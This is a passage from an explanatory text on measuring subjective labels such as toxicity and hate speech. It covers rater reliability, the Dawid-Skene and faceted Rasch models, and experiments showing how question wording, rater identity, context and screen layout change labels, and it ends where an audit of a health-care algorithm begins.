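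If five raters score each comment and their errors are independent, the site can use the mean score. The true value is the same in all five scores, so averaging leaves its variance at 1. The errors partly cancel, so the variance of their mean is 1/5. The reliability of the mean is therefore 1/(1 + 0.2) = 0.83.

Now suppose that half of each rater's error variance of 1 comes from a mistake that all raters share, such as taking swearing for toxicity. With five raters, the observed variance is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 1.6, and true toxicity accounts for 1/1.6 = 63% of it. With an unlimited number of raters, this share would rise only to 1/1.5 = 67%, because averaging doesn't remove the shared mistake.

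Researchers cannot directly see when raters share a mistake, because nobody has the true values. They usually estimate reliability from how well the raters' scores match, and that calculation counts a shared mistake as part of the true value.

| Raters per comment | Independent errors: share of variance due to true toxicity | Half of the error shared: share due to true toxicity | Half of the error shared: reliability estimated from agreement |
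|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Errors that raters share increase their agreement without making their scores more valid. If the true value accounts for half the variance in each rater's scores, the correlation between two raters is 0.5 when their errors are independent and 0.75 when they share half of their error variance.

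### Dawid and Skene's model

A simple average gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. Their model assumes that each comment has one true category and each rater has a set of error rates, such as how often the rater answers "toxic" for toxic comments and for non-toxic ones.

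The algorithm starts with a guess at the true categories, for example from majority votes, and computes each rater's error rates as if the guess were right. It then estimates the categories again, giving more weight to raters who appear accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose half of all comments are toxic and the algorithm estimates these rates for three invented raters. Ana answers "toxic" for 90% of toxic comments and 10% of the others. Ben and Cleo each answer "toxic" for 60% of toxic comments and 40% of the others. Ana marks a new comment as toxic, while Ben and Cleo do not. A majority vote would label it non-toxic. But Ana's answer is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely if the comment is toxic as if it is not, and Ben's and Cleo's answers are each 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 as likely. The odds that the comment is toxic are therefore 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4 to 1, a probability of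 80%.

Multiplying the three ratios is correct only if the raters make their mistakes independently. If Ben and Cleo both mistook swearing for toxicity and Ana did not, they would keep agreeing with each other, and the algorithm would probably rate Ana as inaccurate. The method is good at finding a rater who clicks at random among others who try, but it offers little protection against mistakes that most raters share.

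### One truth per comment, or one per rater

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each comment has one true label. Chew and colleagues also consider the possibility that it has a different one for each rater:

μₙⱼ = μₙ + δₙⱼ

The new term δₙⱼ is the stable difference between rater j's understanding of comment n and the shared understanding μₙ. In the paper's example, one person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does. Both labels can be correct if each rater has their own true label for the comment, whereas at least one rater is mistaken if the comment has a single true label.

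Raters can still make mistakes by their own standards. A rater who considers sarcasm offensive may fail to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss". To tell such a mistake from a real difference of opinion, researchers have to ask the raters whether they stand by their labels.

For the VariErr dataset, four people read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each answer. Two months later, the same four people went through everyone's answers and explanations, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense without knowing who had written it.

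Chew and colleagues use these judgements to test whether a task has one truth or several. They model the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that judge k accepts the answer that labeller j gave to item n:

log-odds of acceptance = constant + labellerⱼ + judgeₖ + itemₙ + pairⱼₖ

The last term captures whether a particular judge is especially inclined to accept a particular labeller's reasoning. If items vary far more than anything else, everyone struggles with the same items, which fits one shared truth. If labellers and pairs vary far more than items, people differ in stable ways and some of them think alike, which fits individual truths. From 7,710 judgements, Chew and colleagues obtained these variances:

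| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

They conclude that individual truths describe the data better, mainly because judges and pairs differ. But the result looks mixed by their own formal criterion. Individual truths should make labellers and pairs together vary more than items, but their combined variance is 0.25, about a quarter of the variance between items. Items do not dominate either, since judges vary slightly more than items do. The variation between judges may also reflect how readily people approve of an explanation, rather than which label they think is right.

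Four people also provide little information about how much people vary. The 16 pairs include each person judging their own work, so a tendency to find one's own reasoning sensible would also increase the pair variance. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people might accept each other's answers because they use the same shortcut, such as counting the words that two sentences share.

They also fitted separate models for two definitions of an error. When an error was a departure from the consensus label, items varied more than labellers (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale). When an error was an answer whose explanation its author later rejected, labellers varied more than items (1.19 and 0.05). Whether errors seem to come mainly from items or from labellers therefore depends heavily on the definition of an error, and these two models do not show which definition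 is right.

The odds that an answer departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items, but the odds that people would reject their own explanation were only 0.68 times as high. Chew and colleagues take the second figure to mean that people saw their answers to ambiguous items as coherent even when others disagreed. However, both figures partly follow from the definition of ambiguity. An item counts as ambiguous if people accepted more than one label for it, so a dissenter who stands by a label helps to make the item ambiguous.

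The evidence for situational noise is weaker still. The model has a term for two "trials", with a standard deviation of 0.22, but these are two ways of scoring the same answer, one of which takes the explanation into account. Nobody labelled the items twice, so the difference between the trials is a poor measure of the effects of tiredness or distraction.

### Aggregating labels or keeping the disagreement

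The case for aggregation is strongest when raters are trying to find the same answer and sometimes make mistakes. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.5, averaging five raters with independent errors raises it to 0.83. A model trained on the five individual answers is exposed to errors that averaging would have reduced. Some disagreement is error even by the raters' own standards. In VariErr, Chew and colleagues' model implies that a typical labeller later rejected around 7% of their own explanations. A site also needs a single decision on whether to show a comment, even when raters disagree.

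A majority vote gives the same label whether raters split three to two or agree unanimously. It can also systematically favour the largest group of raters. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset in which over 80% of the raters identified as white. If Black and white raters read a comment about Black people differently, a majority vote will usually record the white raters' reading. Sachdeva and colleagues argue that disagreement often carries information about the raters' perspectives, and that datasets should include every rater's answers.

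If raters disagree because everyone struggles with the same items, Chew and colleagues recommend clearer instructions and less ambiguous items. If raters disagree because they apply different standards, Chew and colleagues recommend collecting more information about the raters and training models on the range of answers. Storing the individual answers seems sensible in either case, because a team can compute a majority vote from them later but cannot recover them from the vote.

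But storing them still leaves decisions to make. If a model predicts that 40% of raters would find the bus-fare comment toxic, someone has to decide whether that is enough to justify removing it, and whether some readers' reactions should count more than others'.

### A scale for hate speech

If different raters label different comments, a comment's average rating also depends on which raters it got. Essay marking has the same problem when one student gets a strict examiner and another a generous one. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) adapted a method from educational testing to correct for differences between raters, and built the dataset that Sachdeva and colleagues later described.

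The method belongs to *item response theory*, a family of models in which each answer depends on properties of the person and of the question. In the basic version, named after Georg Rasch, a student's chance of answering an exam question correctly depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The "faceted" version adds further influences, such as the examiner. For hate speech, the comment takes the place of the student. Researchers also apply item response models to benchmarks, with AI systems as the students.

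Kennedy and colleagues did not rely on one yes-or-no question. They described a spectrum that runs from supportive speech about a group, through neutral speech, to hostility, dehumanisation, violence and calls for genocide. They then wrote questions about different parts of it. Nine of the ten questions had five ordered answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The tenth asked directly whether the comment contains hate speech. The model estimated a difficulty for each question:

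| What the question asks about the comment | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| How negative is its sentiment? | −2.62 |
| Is it disrespectful to the group? | −2.26 |
| Does it attack or defend the group? | −1.10 |
| Is it insulting? | −0.94 |
| Does it call the group inferior? | −0.51 |
| Does it dehumanise the group? | 0.61 |
| Is it humiliating? | 0.63 |
| Does it contain hate speech? | 0.86 |
| Does it call for violence? | 2.22 |
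| Does it call for mass killing? | 3.11 |

A high difficulty means only very hateful comments tend to get the more hateful answers. The order broadly matches the spectrum Kennedy and colleagues described beforehand, and they count this match as evidence of validity.

The equation compares neighbouring answers to a question:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − dᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

- pₖ is the probability that rater j gives comment n the answer k on question i, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next milder answer.
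- θₙ is the comment's hate speech score, the quantity that the researchers want.
- dᵢ is the difficulty of the question.
- αⱼ is the *severity* of the rater.
- τₖ is the extra step from one answer to the next.

A severe rater is one who rarely calls a comment hateful, because severity means giving low scores and a low score here means "not hateful". The steps τₖ allow for unequal intervals between answers. The model estimates how far "strongly agree" lies from "agree", so researchers don't have to assume that it equals the distance from "agree" to "neutral". Kennedy and colleagues therefore regard the scores as an interval scale, although this depends on the model being right.

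Kennedy and colleagues illustrate their data with a comment that has a score of 1.92. Its four raters have severities of 0.9, −0.1, −0.5 and 1.2, and the direct question about hate speech has a difficulty of 0.86. With only two answers, yes and no, there is a single step and τ can be set to 0. For the first rater, the log-odds of "yes" are then 1.92 − 0.86 − 0.9 = 0.16, a probability of 54%.

| Severity of the rater | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
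|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 54% |
| −0.1 | 1.16 | 76% |
| −0.5 | 1.56 | 83% |
| 1.2 | −0.14 | 47% |

The model expects these four people to disagree fairly often, even though they are rating the same comment on the same scale.

Estimation works backwards from the raters' answers to the comments' scores. Suppose that half of the raters answer "yes" for each of two comments, so that the log-odds are 0 and θ = 0.86 + α, where α is the raters' severity. If the first comment went to raters with a severity of −1, who flag comments readily, its score is −0.14. If the second went to raters with a severity of 1, its score is 1.86. Counting "yes" votes would rate the comments equally, but adjusting for severity puts them two points apart on a scale from about −8 to 5.

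This only works if different raters rate some of the same comments. If one group rated one set of comments and another group rated the rest, nobody could tell whether a difference in ratings came from the raters' severity or from the comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each person 26 comments, 6 of which came from a common reference set, and had several people rate each of the other comments. This connected all raters in a single network.

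They collected answers about 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, from 11,143 workers on Mechanical Turk. They then removed 3,524 of these workers, nearly a third, and fitted the final model to the answers of the remaining 7,619. (*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* instead gives 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments after exclusions.) Some of the removed workers had finished too quickly or had connected from outside the United States. Others gave answers much more erratic, or much more uniform, than the model predicts. Removing erratic workers probably got rid of many careless answers, but it could also have excluded careful people with an unusual idea of hate speech.

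The estimated reliability of the comment scores was 0.94. Yet *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* reports low agreement on all ten questions, with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic much like Cohen's kappa, below 0.5 on each. These findings are compatible because each score combines many answers and the model attributes part of the disagreement to raters' severity. The model requires each rater to be consistent, so that one number can summarise how that person rates.

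The effect of the severity adjustment is less clear, because Kennedy and colleagues do not compare the comments' scores with and without it. They do find a correlation of 0.60 between the final score and raters' agreement on the direct hate speech question, so this simpler measure accounts for 0.60² = 36% of the variance in the final score. But the final score uses ten questions as well as adjusting for severity, and most of the remaining variance could come from the extra questions.

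Later researchers have used both the scores and the method. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), a study of racial identity and hate speech, uses the corpus and its adjusted scores. In *Identifying Annotator Bias*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis propose using item response models alongside agreement statistics to find outlying raters and improve guidelines.

### Where the hate speech scale can fail

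The model treats a rater's ten answers about a comment as independent, given the comment, the questions and the rater's severity. But a rater who mistakes a joke for a threat will probably answer several questions wrongly. The ten answers then contain less information than ten independent answers would, so a reliability of 0.94 may be too high. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that future work use a model that allows for this dependence between answers.

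Giving each comment one score also assumes that hatefulness has one dimension. It is not obvious whether a politely worded call for violence should rank above or below a string of crude insults. The answers to all ten questions correlate positively, which gives the assumption some support, but the correlations range from 0.31 to 0.93. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) draws eight facets from interviews with seven researchers who had experienced or studied online hate speech. These include who is speaking, who the target is and what the speaker intends. A model can have several dimensions, but a site would then have to decide how to weight the dimensions before it could rank its comments.

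Giving each rater a single severity assumes that the rater is equally strict whoever the comment is about. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) avoids this assumption by fitting a separate Rasch model for comments about each of eight social groups, which gives each participant eight scores. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tested the assumption on the hate speech corpus. They fitted the model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, holding the question difficulties constant, and compared the two severities for each of 4,276 raters.

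For the median Black rater, severity was 0.35 lower for comments about Black people, which multiplies the odds of a more hateful answer by e^0.35 = 1.42. For the median white rater the factor was 0.97, almost no difference. Raters within each group varied widely, and most individual raters showed no statistically clear difference, as expected when each person rated only 26 comments. Unlike experiments that vary the labelling procedure, this analysis finds only a correlation between identity and ratings. But it shows that using one severity per rater leaves out a pattern related to the rater's identity and the group a comment is about.

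The questions may also work differently for different raters. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the ten questions, and placed them on the scale estimated from human answers. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median human rater. Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term for each combination of question and model, which should be close to zero if one severity describes a model well. Thirty of the 90 terms were statistically significant, far more than chance would produce. All nine models answered "yes" to the direct hate speech question more readily than expected from their overall severity. They generally flagged dehumanisation, violence and genocide less readily than expected.

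Their analysis also gives a real case of high agreement on a faulty scale. If the five answers to a question work as intended, the steps τₖ increase, since "strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree". The steps were out of order for the language models' answers to the violence question, so at least one of the five answers was not the most likely at any level of hatefulness. The models' agreement on that question was still high, with an alpha of 0.76.

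## Experiments that change the labelling procedure and keep the text the same

A statistical model fitted to one set of labels cannot show how the labels would have changed if researchers had asked raters a different question or shown them more of the conversation. To find out, researchers have to label the same texts by two procedures and compare the labels. In the experiments below, the two sets often differ by more than mistakes would explain, though the differences range from about one percentage point to twenty. If a toxicity label recorded a plain fact about the text, as a word count does, the two sets would differ only because of mistakes.

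Some labels would differ even if the procedure stayed the same, because a second group of raters would not answer exactly like the first. Suppose a fifth of all possible raters would call a certain comment toxic. Two groups of three, following identical instructions, would then give it different majority labels 19% of the time. This variation mostly cancels out in averages over thousands of labels, but not in counts of the individual comments whose label changed.

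A real difference between the labels may mean that the procedures measure the same construct, with more error in one of them, or that they measure different constructs. A rough test is to imagine a rater with unlimited patience who knows everything relevant about the comment. If this rater would answer the same way under both procedures, the difference between ordinary raters' labels is error; otherwise, the constructs differ.

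### What the rater is asked

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 British workers on Mechanical Turk to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to ignore what other people might think. The second group was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, was told to set aside personal feelings, and could open detailed guidelines. The third group got the same question as the second but only a one-sentence definition, which described hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or at someone for belonging to it.

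| What raters received | Average agreement between raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. It is low in the first group, despite 74% agreement, because one of the two answers was much more common. If 80% of all answers are the same, two people who answer at random in those proportions agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

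The agreement figures imply that the less common answer, presumably "hateful", made up about 20% of labels in the first group and 17% in the second. So the guidelines seem to have had little effect on how often raters chose this answer, but a large effect on whether they chose it for the same posts.

The third group's results show that the wording of the question did not produce the high agreement. The posts its raters disagreed about also tended to be the ones that divided the first group, and Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. This is a problem for the many datasets that rely on a short definition, like the one about making people leave a discussion.

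Röttger and colleagues chose only hard cases, posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, so the guidelines would probably make less difference to ordinary posts. They also tested only one set of guidelines, and a set with different rules might have produced equally high agreement on different labels.

An ideal rater could find a post hateful and still see that it breaks no rule. The first two groups therefore measured different constructs, as Röttger and colleagues intended. One procedure was designed for surveying people's beliefs and the other for applying a policy. The third group is harder to classify, because its raters were asked about a policy but their answers look like personal reactions.

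Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that two labelling procedures that seem logically equivalent produced different labels. They wrote four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of Mechanical Turk workers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted an object as a violation if a worker found at least one. Another group read the code, said whether the object violated it and then picked the features that justified their answer. Each code had 2,000 objects (photographs or comments), and 20 people judged each object in each condition.

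The answers of the people who only described features implied more violations. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly for 38% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about. They differed significantly for only 3.5% of the comments, which is no more than chance could produce at the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence for comments comes from the average over all 2,000 rather than from particular ones.

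Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. The people who judged violations knew the code's purpose, so another group described features with a hint about that purpose, such as that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome". The gap remained. On a subsample, asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the verdict before or after the reasons. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone.

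Part of the gap may come from the number of questions. The descriptive group answered three yes-or-no questions, and a single "yes" counted as a violation. If a careless rater wrongly says "yes" to 5% of such questions, 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% of harmless objects would be labelled violations, compared with 5% with one question. This can't be the whole explanation, because people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when judging violations. But those people chose features from a list to justify their verdict, and someone who has just answered "no violation" has little reason to pick any.

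The gap carried over to trained models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct verdicts. The models trained on labels derived from descriptions wrongly flagged more objects. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data.

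"High sugar content" has no fixed boundary, and it seems reasonable to draw the line higher when a ban depends on it. On that reading, the two groups measured slightly different constructs. If the boundary were fixed, an ideal rater would give matching answers in both conditions, and the gap would be error. A site that asks raters "Is this comment insulting?" and deletes every comment they say "yes" to is treating their descriptions as judgments that the comments should be deleted.

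### Who answers

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Google researchers kept the questions fixed and changed the raters. Raters in one pool identified as African American, those in another as LGBTQ, and those in a control pool as neither. Each pool rated the same 25,500 news-site comments, giving five ratings per comment. The researchers had chosen two thirds of the comments because they mention African American or LGBTQ people.

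On average, the pools hardly differed. The odds that a control rater would give a more toxic rating were 0.957 times the odds for an LGBTQ rater. At that ratio, if LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments toxic, control raters would call 9.6% toxic. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly on toxicity. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.714 times those of the African American pool, but control raters were slightly more likely than African American raters to see insults.

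The pools differed by more than these averages on some comments. On about 12% of comments, the mean rating of the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool's by at least 1, on a scale from −2 to 1. One commenter remarked that a news story had left out that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called the comment toxic and none of the control raters did. Another commenter complained sarcastically that a man wasn't "brown enough" for people to call him a terrorist. All of the control raters called that comment toxic and none of the African American raters did, perhaps because the control raters took the sarcasm literally.

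The researchers picked these examples from the 100 largest gaps, so they are not typical. The 12% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because chance alone can produce large gaps. If people in general split evenly between "toxic" (−1) and "not toxic" (1) on a comment, the average ratings of two groups of five from the same pool would differ by at least 1 in 11% of cases. Most comments are less divisive than that, so identity probably does account for some of the 12%. But each pool supplied only five ratings per comment, so nobody can measure how often two groups of five from the same pool would actually differ this much. Of the comments with large gaps, 71% mention one of the two groups, compared with about 50% of those with no gap. This is some support for an identity effect, although comments about identity may simply divide everyone more.

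Recruitment may also have narrowed the differences. The raters were all aged 18 to 35, and the company that hired them chose the candidates who scored highest on a test with answers supplied by the researchers. Since nobody can assign identities at random, the pools may also differ in other respects, such as education.

The researchers trained one model per pool and scored each by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. On HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate speech detectors, the model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels scored higher than the one trained on the control pool's labels (0.792 vs 0.746). On Civil Comments, which ordinary crowd raters labelled, it scored lower (0.869 vs 0.903). A developer choosing between the models would first have to decide whose labels to test against.

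The ideal rater would know how African American, LGBTQ and other readers react to a comment, but would still need to be told whose reactions to count. The study's definition refers to making people leave a discussion but does not specify which people. If it means readers in general, each pool's ratings measure the same construct imperfectly, but if it means the people a comment is about, the pools' ratings measure different things.

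Recruiting people with relevant experience may not be enough to bring that experience into their labels. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested whether it matters if raters recall their experience before labelling. They recruited 104 people, half of whom had direct experience of the topic, for example as migrants. Each person rated ten posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale of harm. The researchers designed these synthetic posts to look like ordinary opinions while echoing hostile rhetoric.

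Before labelling, 60 of the participants read about a local dispute and discussed their own lives with a chatbot, which turned the conversation into a short first-person account that they could reread as they worked. The other 44 labelled the posts without doing this. Those who had used the chatbot rated the posts as more harmful, with a mean of 3.12 against 2.78, and chose "clearly harmful" 17.3% of the time instead of 9.5%. They also agreed with each other less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 against 0.11, though both values are close to chance. Relevant experience by itself made no significant difference to the harm ratings.

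Raters' written reasons changed too. In a subsample of 24 people, the share of reasons that relied only on a post's literal wording fell from 41% to 13%, and the share that drew on the rater's own position rose from 21% to 51%.

The study is small, and Munir and colleagues call it preliminary. The two groups rated slightly different mixes of posts: 60% of those who had the conversation were assigned to immigration, compared with 45% of the others. This difference cannot explain all of the increase in ratings, because 25 of the 30 posts got a higher mean rating after the conversation. A more serious worry is that people who have just talked about prejudice may think the researchers want them to find it in the posts. Munir and colleagues reply that such pressure would have made the ratings more alike. Pressure to notice harm might do that, but asking people to think about their own lives could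 also push their ratings in different directions.

The written reasons suggest that the conversation moved the question from "Is this harmful?" towards "What does this mean to someone like me?", which is a different construct. One could instead argue that it reduced error, because the ideal rater already has every relevant memory in mind. Guidelines raised agreement sharply in the study by Röttger and colleagues, while recalled experience lowered it here, if anything, and both were choices by the people who designed the task.

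### What the rater sees

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) varied what raters knew about each tweet's author. The study focused on African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find offensive are ordinary or friendly. Mechanical Turk workers rated 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each condition and five ratings per tweet per condition. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw which dialect it was probably written in, and a third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. All workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African American English, the shares of "yes" answers were as follows.

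| What raters knew | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All these reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether the raters themselves were offended. But the wording of the question made at least as much difference as the information did. Among raters who saw only the tweet, the question about "anyone" got 15.6 points more "yes" answers than the question about "you", while information about race lowered the "anyone" figure by 12.4 points.

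Software assigned the dialect labels based on word choice, so workers were acting on a guess about the author. About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues mention that some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

"Offensive to you" and "offensive to anyone" are different constructs, since an ideal rater can truthfully answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. The dialect label reduces error if the site's operators want to know what a tweet means among the people it was written for, because it gives raters a fact they lacked. If the operators instead want to predict how strangers who know nothing about the author will react, the label makes the raters less like those strangers.

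Earlier comments in a thread can also change how a comment reads. "Great argument!" looks like praise until the reader sees that it answers someone who has just called another user stupid. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Toxicity Detection*. They had two separate groups of crowdworkers rate the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with three people per group rating each comment. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion title and the *parent comment*, the one being answered.

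| | Toxic with parent | Not toxic with parent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic without parent | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Not toxic without parent | 9 | 230 | 239 |
| Total | 16 | 234 | 250 |

The label changed for 13 comments, which made up 5.2% of all comments but 65% of the 20 that at least one group labelled toxic.

Some of the 13 changes must be due to chance, because each label comes from only three people. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report a statistically significant rise in toxicity when raters saw the parent comment, but the changed labels alone are weak evidence that the parent tends to raise labels. If it were equally likely to raise or lower a label, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur 27% of the time. Their larger dataset is more convincing, with raters labelling 0.6% of 10,000 comments as toxic without the parent and 1.5% of another 10,000 with it.

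Pavlopoulos and colleagues also asked only the workers who saw the parent whether it was less, more or equally toxic. They added this question because workers in trials with longer stretches of conversation had tended to ignore the context, but the question may have made people look harder for toxicity.

*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) extends the idea by defining a post's *context sensitivity* as the amount by which its toxicity score changes when raters see the parent post. The paper also points out that the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, was trained on ratings made without the parent post. Testing it against ratings made with the parent post therefore measures the difference between the two procedures as well as the classifier's mistakes.

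Raters can still disagree when they see the conversation. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages label just under 3,000 Reddit comments inside their threads. When the labels differed, Schouten and colleagues found that the raters had often interpreted the same comment in different but defensible ways. All the raters saw the thread, so the dataset cannot be used to measure how much seeing the thread changed the labels.

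Under the site's definition of toxicity, hiding the parent comment from raters seems to introduce error rather than change the construct. The people who might leave the discussion can see the parent comment, so an ideal rater would take it into account. This reasoning would not apply to a filter on search results, where readers see a comment on its own.

### How the screen is arranged

Ideally, the arrangement of the buttons would affect a rater's labels as little as possible. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned each of 917 raters to one of five arrangements, with the same 3,000 tweets, definitions and examples in each. Every tweet got three ratings per arrangement.

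| Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

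Changing the arrangement shifted the share of tweets labelled offensive by up to 7.4 percentage points and the share labelled hate speech by up to 6.7. Raters gave the fewest labels of both kinds when they saw both categories on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this design is the most common because it takes the fewest clicks. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the categories side by side may have led them to treat them as alternatives. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Kern and colleagues say they should have included a version of the single screen with the options in reverse order.

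The effect of question order is less stable. In arrangements B and C, raters found hate speech in 29.6% of tweets when the hate speech question came first and 28.2% when it came second. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found a much larger gap, 46.6% against 39.3%. Kern and colleagues write that the converse held for offensive language, but the figures they quote do not show this. Raters found slightly less offensive language when that question came first (33.8%) than when it came second (35.4%).

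They also trained BERT, an older language model often used for classification, on the labels from each arrangement, ten times per arrangement. Models trained on single-screen labels were the worst at recognising offensive language. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on offensive and on other tweets) was 77.2% on test labels from all five arrangements, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the other models. For hate speech, balanced accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, and the single-screen models were not the worst. Models did no better on test labels from their own arrangement than on labels from the other arrangements.

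The agreement figures give some idea of which differences the models learned. For offensive language, the majority labels from arrangements B to E agreed with each other with an alpha of 0.70 to 0.74, while the predictions of models trained on them agreed much more, at 0.86 to 0.90. This suggests that much of the disagreement between these labels was noise that the models could not learn. The increase was smaller for the single screen. Its labels agreed with those from the other arrangements at 0.63 to 0.66, and the predictions of models trained on its labels agreed with those of the other models at 0.68 to 0.75. The single screen therefore seems to have changed the labels in a way that depends on the text and that the models learned.

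The effects of the layout may not all be error, because the definition was not entirely clear. It described offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", but raters could choose both labels for one tweet and saw an example that deserved both. Someone who saw both boxes together may have followed the definition and ticked only one. In that case the layout influenced which version of the construct raters used, whereas an ideal rater with a clear definition would have ignored it.

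The order of the texts can matter as well as the order of the questions. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined three crowdsourced datasets and found that a rater's label for one item was related to their label for the item before it. Raters sometimes repeated the previous label and sometimes shifted in the opposite direction. One of the raters for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) similarly reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores, though this is one person's impression and not an experimental result. Such an effect is error under almost any definition, since a comment does not become less toxic because a worse one came before it. The Estonian team showed each rater the texts in a different random order, which at least keeps the error from affecting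 the same texts every time.

### Which version is right

Such an experiment can show that two procedures give different labels, but not which labels are right, because nobody has a record of the comments' true toxicity.

Researchers therefore rely on their own assumptions about which version is better. Balagopalan and colleagues tested all their models against direct verdicts, which favours models trained on direct verdicts. This makes sense if the aim is to reproduce human judgements of violations, but researchers could choose a different aim. Pavlopoulos and colleagues assumed that labels made with the parent comment are more reliable, and Sap and colleagues treated the drop in "offensive" labels for African American English as a reduction in bias. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither follows from the ratings. Kern and colleagues leave open whether each tweet has one true label.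 If it does, they write, the layout adds noise, but if the labels from different layouts are equally valid, researchers change the concept when they change the layout.

Predictive evidence can sometimes help to choose between two procedures. A site that defines toxicity by its effect on discussions could check whether people left after the comments that the two procedures label differently. If showing annotators the parent comment changes 5.2% of labels, as in the small Wikipedia experiment, the site would have to label about 19,000 comments with both procedures to get 1,000 with differing labels.

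Such a test could show that one procedure is better, but only for that definition. It would not help a site enforce a rule against hate speech much, since a post can break the rule without driving anyone away. The site would have to decide whose reading of the rule counts, for example its policy team's or that of the people the post is about.

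## Audits of deployed systems: health-care costs and the Perspective API

Some deployed systems measure things that are better recorded than toxicity. An *audit* compares such a system's outputs with outside evidence, such as patients' blood tests, to find out how the system treats the people or texts it scores.

### Choosing patients by their costs

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to decide who should get one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), audited one of the most widely used.

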